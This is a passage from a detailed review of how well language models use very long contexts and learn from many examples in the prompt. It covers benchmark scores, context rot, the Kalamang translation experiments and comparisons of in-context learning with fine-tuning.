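The 100% score shows that Fern can use information from any point in the ten million tokens to answer a question. The 90% score shows that similar sentences sometimes mislead it. Missed passages alone don't easily explain the 45% score. If Fern found each of two passages 90% of the time, independently, it would find both 81% of the time. To score 45%, it would have to find each passage only 67% of the time, or find both and then often fail to connect them. Some of the loss may have nothing to do with length, since a small model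 also gets some of these questions wrong when the passages are short. Measuring how much is due to length would require Fern's score on the same questions in a short prompt.

So a company could use Fern to look up a setting in ten million tokens of logs with some confidence. But the company should expect many wrong answers if it asks which earlier change caused a later fault, because Fern would have to find at least two passages and work out how they are linked.

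For Savant, Subquadratic reports an average of 92.6% across all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens. An average can hide a weakness like Fern's. A model that scored 98% on eleven tasks and 63% on the other two would also average 92.6%.

Subquadratic also reports that Savant scores 68% on LongBench v2 and 84.5% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents. On AA-LCR it lists GPT-6 Luna at 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 82.2%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81.8% and Gemini Hydrogen at 72.3%. Savant's lead over GPT-6 Luna is too small to be meaningful. The documents for an AA-LCR question average about 100,000 tokens in total, a fortieth of Savant's window. The test therefore shows that Savant reasons well over documents that are long by ordinary standards, but it doesn't measure reasoning over four million tokens.

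### Context rot and its causes

"Context rot" is a decline in a model's output quality as its context grows, even when the context still contains everything the model needs. Willison traces the term to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. The commenter blamed the distractions and dead ends that accumulate in a conversation. With Gemini 2.5, the commenter saw the decline start at around 100,000 tokens, even when the context was good.

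The effect of length is hard to measure on its own because a longer input often means more work. In LongCodeEdit, a file twice as long has twice as many functions to check, so a lower score could come from the extra checking. Chroma therefore kept its tasks simple and tried to vary only the length. It used needles that matched the question in meaning but not in wording, changed the surrounding text, asked questions about long conversations, and had models copy out a series of repeated words. Performance still fell as the input grew. The copying task is the weakest evidence of the four because the answer gets longer with the input.

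Part of the explanation is probably arithmetic. To turn attention scores into shares, a model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that one relevant token scores s points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. With n tokens in the context, its share of the attention is:

share = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

If s is 10, the relevant token gets 84% of the attention in a context of 4,096 tokens, 15% at 128,000 and 2% at a million. To keep 84% at a million tokens, it would need a lead of 15.5 points. A lead that is large enough in a short text can therefore be far too small in a long one. This doesn't put a hard limit on length, because models can learn larger leads and have many attention heads.

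Distractors make this worse, because some other tokens score nearly as high as the relevant one, and a longer text contains more of them. In a harder version of LongCodeEdit, nrehiew removed the test cases that showed how each function should behave and filled the space with more functions. The models' scores fell to between 60% and 70% even at 8,000 tokens, and they mostly failed by picking the wrong function. He suspects that correct functions distracted them. But removing the test cases also took away useful information, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the distractors.

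Training also affects how much of a long context a model can use. Good long documents are scarce, so a model gets little practice at connecting facts hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. The Tencent experiment described earlier fits this explanation, since the model learned to repeat a hidden sentence long before its answers to harder questions stopped improving. Subquadratic says it trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens, which was practical because its form of attention needs less compute.

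A model's own mistakes also stay in the context, where it reads them again at every step. Breunig (2026) calls this context poisoning in *The State of Context Engineering*. His example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a Pokémon game in which the player has to bring a thirsty guard a drink. The drink is lemonade in the 1996 version and tea in the 2004 remake. The model wrongly treated the tea as necessary and, according to Google's report, spent many hours looking for it. A larger window would not have helped, and might have kept the mistake in the context for longer.

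Breunig distinguishes this from context distraction, in which a model relies too much on a long context and neglects what it learned in training; context confusion, in which irrelevant material affects the answer; and context clash, in which parts of the context contradict each other. All four can happen in a short prompt, but a long one creates more opportunities for them.

### How fast models have improved

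Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models' ability to use long inputs was improving faster than their context windows were growing. On two long-context tests, the input length at which the top models reached 80% accuracy had risen more than 250-fold in nine months.

Measuring usable context by the longest input at which a model scores at least 80% can exaggerate progress. When accuracy falls slowly with length, a small improvement in accuracy greatly increases the measured length. A model that scores 79% at every length from 4,000 tokens to a million fails at all of them. If a new version scores 81% throughout, it passes at a million tokens, although it answers only two more questions in a hundred correctly.

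Other evidence points to fast improvement, though less than 250-fold. Willison quotes a January 2025 comment by Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool aider, that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. That June, the Hacker News commenter put the limit for Gemini 2.5 at about 100,000. These are two users' impressions of different models, but nrehiew's measurements for the best models of 2025 are consistent with the later figure. A year after the Hacker News comment, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links at a million tokens.

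Models have kept getting better at using long contexts since the largest developers settled on windows of a million tokens. On direct links, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 score within a tenth of a point of each other at 256,000 tokens, but at a million tokens Mythos 5 makes a little over half as many errors as Mythos Preview.

### How to read an advertised window

To estimate how much of an advertised window is useful, a buyer or safety tester needs the model's scores on a task like the intended one, both at the intended length and in a short prompt. Without the short-prompt score, they can't tell whether a model that gets 70% at a million tokens lost 25 points to length or lost none.

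Published results often lack one of these. Mai and Attia compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to ten million tokens, but to fit every model they used inputs of at most 128,000 tokens, just over 1% of the largest window. Results near the limit usually come from the developer, and outsiders can't always repeat them. Anthropic notes that the longest GraphWalks problems slightly exceed the million tokens its public service accepts, so its customers can't run them.

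Where no such score exists, the type of task is the best guide to how much context a model can use. A model can probably find a distinctive name or number even when the prompt is close to the length limit. Accuracy is likely to fall much earlier when the relevant passages resemble many others, when the question shares no words with them, or when the answer depends on several passages at once. In those cases, a user may get better answers from a shorter prompt that contains only the relevant documents, even if everything would fit.

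## What can a model learn from hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt?

A model can use examples in its prompt to learn things its training never covered, such as the vocabulary of a tiny language or an unusual way of labelling data. On other tasks, including mathematics, examples mostly help it use skills it already has. Examples help least when their pattern is hard to work out. In most experiments, the gains stop long before a million-token window is full.

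### The first large experiments

In April 2024, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the million-token context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro to test prompts with far more examples than earlier models could hold. The largest prompts contained 8,192 examples, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers discover impressive learning capabilities in long context LLMs*.

When Gemini translated into Kurdish and Tamil, going from 1 example to 10 made almost no difference, the blogger gonzoml reports in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. With 997 examples, its scores were 4.5% higher for Kurdish and 1.5% higher for Tamil than with one. These gains are small, but they put Gemini ahead of Google Translate in both languages. Language models had trailed Google Translate the most in these two languages, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM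 performance, study finds*.

In one planning task, the model had to move packages between two or three cities by truck and plane. Its success rate rose sharply over the first 10 examples, rose slightly between 10 and 400, and then jumped at 800, but it stayed far below that of specialised planning software. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the same model's score on a logistics test rose from under 50% with one example to 77% with 400. On another planning test, however, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped improving at 40 examples, when it scored about 48%.

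More examples sometimes made results worse. When the model summarised news articles, quality rose up to about 50 examples and then fell, and the summaries began to include invented dates and times. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain the decline. When the model used the same examples to summarise a different collection of articles, quality kept rising up to 500 examples.

### When good examples are scarce

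People can label a thousand customer letters fairly quickly, but experts would need months to write a thousand worked solutions to graduate-level science questions. Agarwal and colleagues tried two ways to do without expert-written solutions.

In the first, which they called reinforced in-context learning, the model writes the examples:

1. The researchers collect problems whose final answers they know.
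2. The model writes several solutions to each problem, with its reasoning.
3. A program discards every solution with a wrong final answer.
4. The remaining problems and solutions go into the prompt as examples.

The filter checks only the answer, so it also lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Even so, on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model did better with its own solutions than with human ones. On eight reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it almost always did better with its own solutions than with a standard prompt containing three human-written ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose until the prompt held 125 examples, then fell as more were added.

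The second method, unsupervised in-context learning, leaves out the solutions. The prompt contains a list of problems, a note that the next question will be similar, and instructions for the format of the answer. On MATH, this method also beat prompts with human-written solutions. On GPQA, it was erratic and usually worse than the first method.

A list of problems without their solutions can't teach a model how to solve them. If the list helps, the model must already have had the skill, and the list made it more likely to use that skill. The same is probably true of much of the gain from prompting a model with its own solutions, because it could already write them. The examples remind it which methods suit this kind of problem and how to set out the answer.

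### Overriding what a model learned in training

Swapping labels tests whether a model can learn from examples that contradict its training. In an ordinary prompt for sorting reviews, favourable reviews are labelled "positive", so a model could ignore the examples and still do well. Agarwal and colleagues rotated the labels, so that negative reviews became "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative". A model that relies on the usual meanings of these words gets every answer wrong.

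With only a few examples, Gemini did much worse with the new labels than with ordinary ones. With more examples, its accuracy and its confidence in its answers rose steeply and almost caught up. The same happened with the letters A, B and C as labels. The model therefore learned the new labels from the prompt, at least while the examples were there.

A few examples don't have this effect on small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight ordinary examples for sorting film reviews. The model got 92.5% right, but 89.8% of its answers were the same as those it gave with no examples. The examples corrected some mistakes but didn't change its basic understanding of the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models partly learned swapped labels but predicted them with much less confidence.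 *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, while fine-tuning did much better. These findings don't contradict the Gemini result, which came from a far larger model with far more examples, but they mean that a user can't count on a handful of examples to override a habit from training.

The effect extends to images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models of 2 to 235 billion parameters with up to 32 examples, some of which contradicted what a model would have learned in training.

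### Images

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 14 collections of images, with up to almost 2,000 labelled examples in the prompt. On the ten collections that involved sorting images into categories, both models scored an average of 17 points higher with the best number of examples than with none. The table gives five of Gemini's results. Most of these collections had equal numbers of images in each category, so it is easy to work out how often a model would be right by guessing.

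| Task | Guessing | No examples | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 4 categories | 25% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Skin disease, 7 categories | 14% | 33.3% | 56.5% |
| Land cover from satellites, 10 categories | 10% | 36.2% | 74.2% |
| Land use from satellites, 21 categories | 5% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Whether a drug binds, from a picture of the molecule | 50% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

Without examples, Gemini did no better than chance at identifying the eye diseases, but up to 400 labelled photographs raised its accuracy to 55%. That looks like a skill gained from the prompt, although a doctor could not rely on a model that is wrong almost half the time. Gemini already classified land use correctly nine times out of ten without examples, and adding them mainly removed the remaining errors.

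The molecule task is the clearest failure. Gemini's best score was 111 out of 200, when guessing would get about 100, and a gap of 11 could easily be luck. Jiang and colleagues also picked the best of several prompt sizes after seeing the scores, which favours lucky results. GPT-4o did no better. The models had up to 1,600 examples, so they probably failed because they couldn't detect what the binding molecules had in common.

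On many of the tasks, Gemini's accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold, so adding 900 examples to 100 helped about as much as adding 90 to 10. On 8 of the 14 collections, Gemini was still improving at the largest number of examples tested. GPT-4o improved less steadily and often got worse with a few examples before it got better with many. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not improve at all, so in 2024 this kind of learning depended heavily on the model.

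Labels account for only part of the improvement. Even without any examples, Gemini did better on several datasets when one prompt contained up to 50 unanswered questions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model seeing what kind of images and categories to expect, and partly to its earlier answers serving as examples for later questions.

### Which tasks benefit from more examples

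Extra examples help most when each one adds new information. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Accuracy rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. With so many categories, a model needs a lot of examples to learn to tell them apart.

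On school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, Llama 3.3 70B improved quickly with a few examples and then levelled off. A few examples are enough to show what a good answer looks like, and more add little. Similarly, *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving with more examples on knowledge tasks, such as working out dates, but not on reasoning tasks, such as following objects as they change hands.

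Well-chosen examples can work better than many random ones. When Upasani and colleagues compared ways of filling the prompt for the banking task, their best result came from 77 examples chosen for their similarity to the customer's question. This requires a new search for each question, while a fixed set of thousands can stay in the cache. The advantage of choosing by similarity also shrank as the number of examples grew, because a large set of similar examples contains many near-duplicates.

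### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and it hardly appears on the internet. If a model can translate it, almost all of the model's information about the language must have come from the prompt.

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test for the Kalamang language. As Ruder explains in *True Zero-shot MT*, they supplied the materials a human learner might use: a word list, translated sentences and a linguist's grammar. *Cartridges* (2025) reports 375 sentence pairs outside the grammar. For comparison, Tanzer learned to translate Kalamang himself. He spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then worked through the test over several weeks with access to the sentence pairs and the internet, and he scored higher than every model of the time.

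In early 2024, Google repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose million-token window could hold all the materials at once. Computer Weekly reported that the model's translations scored 4.36 out of 6. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, Google claimed that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book.

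This comparison has weaknesses. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The human learner rated the translations, including his own, and he wasn't fluent. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes Gemini's result as a real ability that fell short of the human's.

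### What the model used from the book

The grammar illustrates its rules with more than a thousand translated Kalamang sentences. A model could learn from these sentences and ignore the explanations around them. To test this, Aycock and colleagues split the book into two parts, one with the translated sentences and words and the other with everything else. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model Google had used.

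Their scores use chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

| In the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
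| The whole book, a word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and the same 400 pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| A few sentence pairs chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Taking out the explanations removed four fifths of the text. Scores fell by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and did not fall for translation into English. The explanations did help when the model had nothing else, but they also contain many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues could predict each prompt's score from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and they found that the explanations added nothing significant beyond this.

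The last row is the most relevant for judging how useful a long context is. About 800 words of well-chosen sentence pairs did better than the whole book in one translation direction and almost as well in the other. All the materials together scored much higher than those 800 words, so the extra text helped, but most of its value came from the word list and the sentence pairs.

A grammar book helped even less with languages that the model partly knew. For Guarani, which has far more speakers and more text online than Kalamang, adding a whole grammar lowered the score for translation into the language from 26.6 to 22.2. Grammatical information did help the model tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It did best at this when given the book's translated sentences and a long list of grammatical features, such as word order, instead of the book's explanations.

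Gemini learned Kalamang vocabulary from the prompt and gained some sense of how the language's sentences are structured. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that it could read an explanation of a grammar rule and apply it in translation.

### The reply from invented languages

Petty and colleagues tested that last ability directly in a newer model, GPT-5. They used a program to generate pairs of artificial languages with nonsense words and rules for translating sentences from one into the other. The model received the rules and a sentence to translate, but no translated examples. Because the rules determine the correct translation, the researchers could check whether the model's answer was exactly right.

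GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammars were small and the sentences were short, so it could translate from rules alone. Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against the earlier conclusion. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards the several thousand that a human language needs, and also fell once sentences passed 20 words.

Word order caused no trouble, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order that fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. GPT-5 most often made vocabulary mistakes, either choosing the wrong word from the target language or leaving a word untranslated. Unfamiliar writing was also a serious problem. When the target language used Hebrew script with vowel marks, no translation was exactly right at any length.

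These results are compatible with those for Kalamang. In the invented languages, each word's translation is one of the rules, so a prompt that holds "only the grammar" also contains a complete dictionary. The rules are precise, while a linguist's grammar is written in prose, with exceptions, for readers who already know the terminology. GPT-5 was also a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experiment shows that a recent model can follow a modest set of explicit rules. It doesn't show how much such a model would get from the explanations in the Kalamang book, and settling that would require repeating the split with a current model.

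Petty and colleagues also found that measures of overlap made translations look much better than a count of exactly correct translations did, a warning that applies to chrF++ scores generally.

### Translation with a million tokens of examples

Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, tested how far the gains continue when text is plentiful. They used two small open models with million-token windows, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Nvidia had extended. The models translated between English or Indonesian and two other languages of Indonesia, Javanese and Sundanese, with 128 to about a million tokens of examples in the prompt.

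On average, the examples raised chrF++ by about 4 points, with most of the gain coming in the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Scores then stayed roughly level before falling somewhere in the second half of the context window. Near the limit, Qwen began to write overlong answers, and it sometimes did no better than it had without examples, or did worse.

The kind of text made a large difference for translation from English into Javanese. Sentence pairs raised Qwen's score from 29.8 to 32.5, while ordinary Javanese web pages raised it only to 30.0. The kind of text mattered less for translation into English, where a collection of instructions and answers written entirely in Javanese raised the score by 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 for sentence pairs. Text in a single language would therefore be useful for languages with few translations, although somebody still has to produce it.

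Larger models can gain much more. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 1,000 sentence pairs in a range of languages with little text online. Depending on the language, 1,000 examples raised its scores for translation out of English by 3.7 to 35.6 points compared with no examples, and by 2.0 to 18.1 points compared with 10. Translation into English improved much less, probably because the model already writes English well.

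The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If a sentence pair takes about 65 tokens, 1,000 pairs fill 65,000 tokens, which is about where the small models stopped improving. The Gemini experiment ended at that length. It shows that a stronger model gets more out of the same amount of text, but not whether such a model would keep improving up to a million tokens.

### New rules and new knowledge

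Examples can also teach a model a rule that contradicts what it knows. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and tests whether models can work out the change from solved problems. In an invented example, the digits 3 and 7 trade places, so 3 + 1 is 8, while 2 + 2 is still 4. Models got about 20% right with no examples, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes still gives the right answer. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. The small model Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 19.4% with both 8 and 64 examples.

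Some rules take hundreds of examples to learn. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a curve that is cut off above a certain height, which three points can't reveal but 300 probably can. In their test, the model sees up to 2,048 input-output pairs from a short, hidden computer program and must predict the output for a new input. Of the 15 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the best got less than 70% right and most got less than 40%. Many stopped improving by 256 examples, even though their windows had room for more. Yan and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading over more and more examples, most of which are barely relevant to the new input.

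*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from explanations and data as well as examples. Specialists wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone delivery system. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on this material. A model with no access to the material solved under 1% of the tasks. With the material, ten leading models of 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

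These low scores have little to do with the size of the window, since the average input was only about 10,400 tokens. GPT-5.1 overlooked something in the material in more than half of its failed answers and misapplied something in more than 60% (many answers contained both errors). The models did worst on tasks that required discovering a law from experimental data or working inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of them on average.

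Strict marking also lowers the scores. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so GPT-5.1 probably met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but 23.7% is still too low as a measure of how much it learned from the material. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those tested and would probably score higher.

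A model that works through related tasks could also learn from its own earlier attempts. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures this with 301 tasks in six sequences, where experience from earlier tasks can help with later ones. The top-ranked system is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, at an average reward of 0.196. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 earned more with plain in-context learning (0.189) than with a separate memory tool (0.148) or a notepad (0.104), although both were meant to improve on plain context.

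## Is learning from many examples in the prompt like training?

Learning from many examples in the prompt is only partly like training. When a model sorts short texts into categories, it seems mostly to find examples similar to the new text and copy their labels. On mathematics problems, choosing similar examples doesn't help, and some models seem to pick up methods from worked solutions, although those methods explain only part of the gain. Fine-tuning on the same data often gives different results, better on some tasks and much worse on others.

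### Two accounts

Suppose a bank's prompt contains 1,000 customer questions with their categories, and a new customer writes "My card still hasn't come". On the copying account, the model finds similar examples, such as "Where is my new card?", and repeats their category. On the procedure account, the model uses all the examples together to work out how to do the task, as it would in training, and applies that to the new question. The two accounts make different predictions. If the model copies, the most similar examples should help most, and the order of the examples should hardly matter.

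Some attention heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) cites a 2022 hypothesis that these heads can also match by meaning. If so, much of in-context learning would be a search for the nearest example. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces this process in a simple sentence-labelling task. The model turns the examples into a kind of index and works out the class of the new sentence. About ninety attention heads then compare that class with the index and copy the matching labels. The analysis does not cover long answers or tasks with many classes.

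*From Copying to Composition* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models did something between copying a similar example and applying the stated rules. The paper itself uses prompts where these two approaches give different answers.

### Limiting what the examples can see

If the model only looks up examples, it shouldn't need to compare them with one another. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), using the 77-category banking task described earlier. They divided the examples into blocks and limited which blocks each example could attend to, but let the new question attend to every example. The table shows the accuracy of an extended version of Llama 2 with 500 examples in blocks of 50.

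| What each example could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier examples | 80.0% |
| Its own block | 18.7% |
| Its own block and the first block | 62.2% |
| Its own block, the first block and the two blocks before its own | 77.5% |

Part of the drop in the second row is probably unrelated to learning, because models give the first tokens of a text a lot of attention and work badly without them. The result in the last row is close to that of full attention. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that extra examples help mainly because the model has more of them to choose from.

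However, the experiment doesn't rule out that combining examples helps. In the last row, an example can attend directly to up to 199 others, and information can travel further by passing from block to block through the model's layers. In the third row, information can't travel between blocks this way, and accuracy is 18 points lower than with full attention.

The results on order are also mixed. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten, which fits the idea that the model copies from the examples. But on a task with 151 categories and 1,169 examples, sorting the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, which wouldn't happen with a simple lookup. In a sorted prompt, an example's neighbours nearly all have the same label, so the model may not pick up what distinguishes that category from the others.

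How much a model copies also depends on its training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on prompts that contained examples. When the examples resembled the question, the models became more likely to copy labels and did worse on questions with no close match. When the examples were random, the models learned to gain little from similar ones. Training on a mix of similar and random examples removed both weaknesses.

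### Worked solutions to reasoning problems

Copying suits the banking task because similar questions usually have the same label, but two similar geometry problems may need different methods. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions to mathematics problems or to questions about detective stories. Four of their main models had a thinking phase, in which they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and four did not.

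The models without a thinking phase improved steadily on sorting tasks as the number of examples grew, but on reasoning tasks their results became unstable and often got worse. Even Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy, so model size doesn't explain the problem. The models with a thinking phase generally improved at mathematics. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.18% to 73.07% as the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, while it wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens. The table gives Qwen3-14B's full results and those of GPT-5.2, which Chung and colleagues added as a check.

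| Accuracy (%) by number of worked solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

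Qwen3-14B's whole gain on geometry came in the last step, from 64 to 128 examples. The model got slightly worse on the detective stories, and GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry at all. The best evidence of a steady rise comes from number theory, where Qwen3-14B's average over five random orders of a fresh set of examples rose from 86.3% to 91.2%.

Chung and colleagues take the shorter thinking as a sign that the model had absorbed the methods and had less left to work out. The model could also have been imitating the short solutions in its prompt. Switching off the thinking phase lowered its geometry score with 128 examples to 65.8%. But thinking helps with hard problems anyway, so without the same comparison at 16 examples, it is unclear how much of the drop has to do with using the examples.

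### Similar questions and the order of examples

To test copying directly, Chung and colleagues filled the prompt with the available examples whose questions were either most or least similar to the new one. The most similar examples worked better on the banking task, but on geometry, number theory and the detective stories they worked worse than both the least similar examples and an unselected set.

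One of the paper's cases shows why. In the new problem, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, a line runs from the right angle to the longest side, and the goal is to find the length of one of the two pieces. The problem closest in wording also involves an unknown length in a diagram of right-angled triangles, but those triangles all have a 60-degree angle, so its solution halves a length twice. That method gives a wrong answer to the new problem, which needs areas or similar triangles.

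Chung and colleagues put the same worked solutions in five random orders and measured how much the scores varied. Order mattered more as they added solutions, whereas in sorting tasks it had mattered less. The result was less clear when they repeated the test with fresh examples. The standard deviation of Qwen2.5-14B's geometry scores rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3-14B's number theory scores it was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128.

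They also tried to find a good order for the examples. They represented each worked solution as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then looked for a path through all the points with few sharp turns, like a textbook that moves gradually from one topic to the next. With 64 examples, this raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 the gain was only 0.2 points. The smoother order did better than an order designed to have sharp turns in all 16 comparisons.

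### How far this counts against copying

These results are hard to explain if the model copies from the examples whose questions look most like the new one. They don't rule out more abstract copying. A separate program judged similarity from the questions alone, but the model also has the solutions in its prompt and may copy from examples that use a suitable method.

Chung and colleagues' most direct test provides only modest evidence that models learn methods. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example, so nearly every solution belonged to the wrong problem. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5 points.

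Both models therefore kept much of their improvement with the wrong solutions. Between 16 and 128 examples, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with the right solutions and 8.1 with the wrong ones, while Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6. So the methods in the solutions account for roughly half of the larger model's gain and much less of the smaller one's. The rest must come from something else in the prompt, perhaps the questions and answers or more exposure to this kind of problem. This fits the earlier finding that a list of problems without solutions can also help.

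Models also did better with example solutions they had written themselves than with those supplied with the problems, even when their own solutions were wrong. With 16 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% on geometry with the supplied solutions and 35.6% with its own solutions that had reached wrong answers. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. If Llama had been learning the content of the solutions, it would hardly have done better with the wrong ones, so the examples probably mostly brought out skills this model already had.

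### Structure that a model picks up but can't use

If in-context learning worked like good training, a model could use what it had learned for a new purpose. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unrelated words placed on a grid that is never shown to the model. The model receives a long list of these words, produced by stepping at random from one square to a neighbouring one.

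In four open models, the internal representations came to reflect the grid, with those of neighbouring words growing more alike. The models could also continue the list correctly. They did much worse when asked, after the list, to name a possible next word, although their representations were just as good.

In a harder test, the model had to learn a second rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, from a few examples. The open models scored about 40% at best. Some scored above 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule when they didn't also have to work out the grid.

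GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect when given the coordinates. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result shows that a model can pick up a structure from its prompt and still be unable to use it for the next task.

### The same data in the prompt and in training

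Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the examples they had used in prompts. With few examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. With several thousand examples, more than would fit in the prompt, full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets. On the task with 151 categories, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. The comparison slightly favoured fine-tuning, because the researchers kept whichever version of the fine-tuned model scored best on the test.

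Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and gave the same strings to 18 open models, either as training data or in the prompt. They then scored each model on whether it gave correct new strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. Fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, and with about 512 strings it brought all of them close to a perfect score. Results from prompting varied widely between models and were worst when the strings used rare tokens. When they changed the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well.

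In their experiments, the same strings tended to be easy or hard for both the fine-tuned and prompted versions of a model when there were few examples, but this similarity weakened with more examples. So as the two versions learned the language better, they learned it in increasingly different ways.

Prompting can be far better than fine-tuning when the task is to draw conclusions from facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never chose the right name when given only the description. When the same sentences were in its prompt instead, it was nearly always right. Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions.

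Lampinen and colleagues largely closed this gap by having a model read the data in its prompt and write out reversed statements and other conclusions. After they added these to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning had apparently failed because the model learned each fact only in the form it appeared in.

### Cost, access and traces

Fine-tuning costs money once, while examples in a prompt cost money with every question. A prompt with 1,000 banking examples uses 27,400 tokens for them. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price for cached text, $0.40 per million tokens, they add about one cent to each question, or about $11,000 to a million questions. A fine-tuned model needs only the new question in its prompt, but hosting a separate model for each task also costs money.

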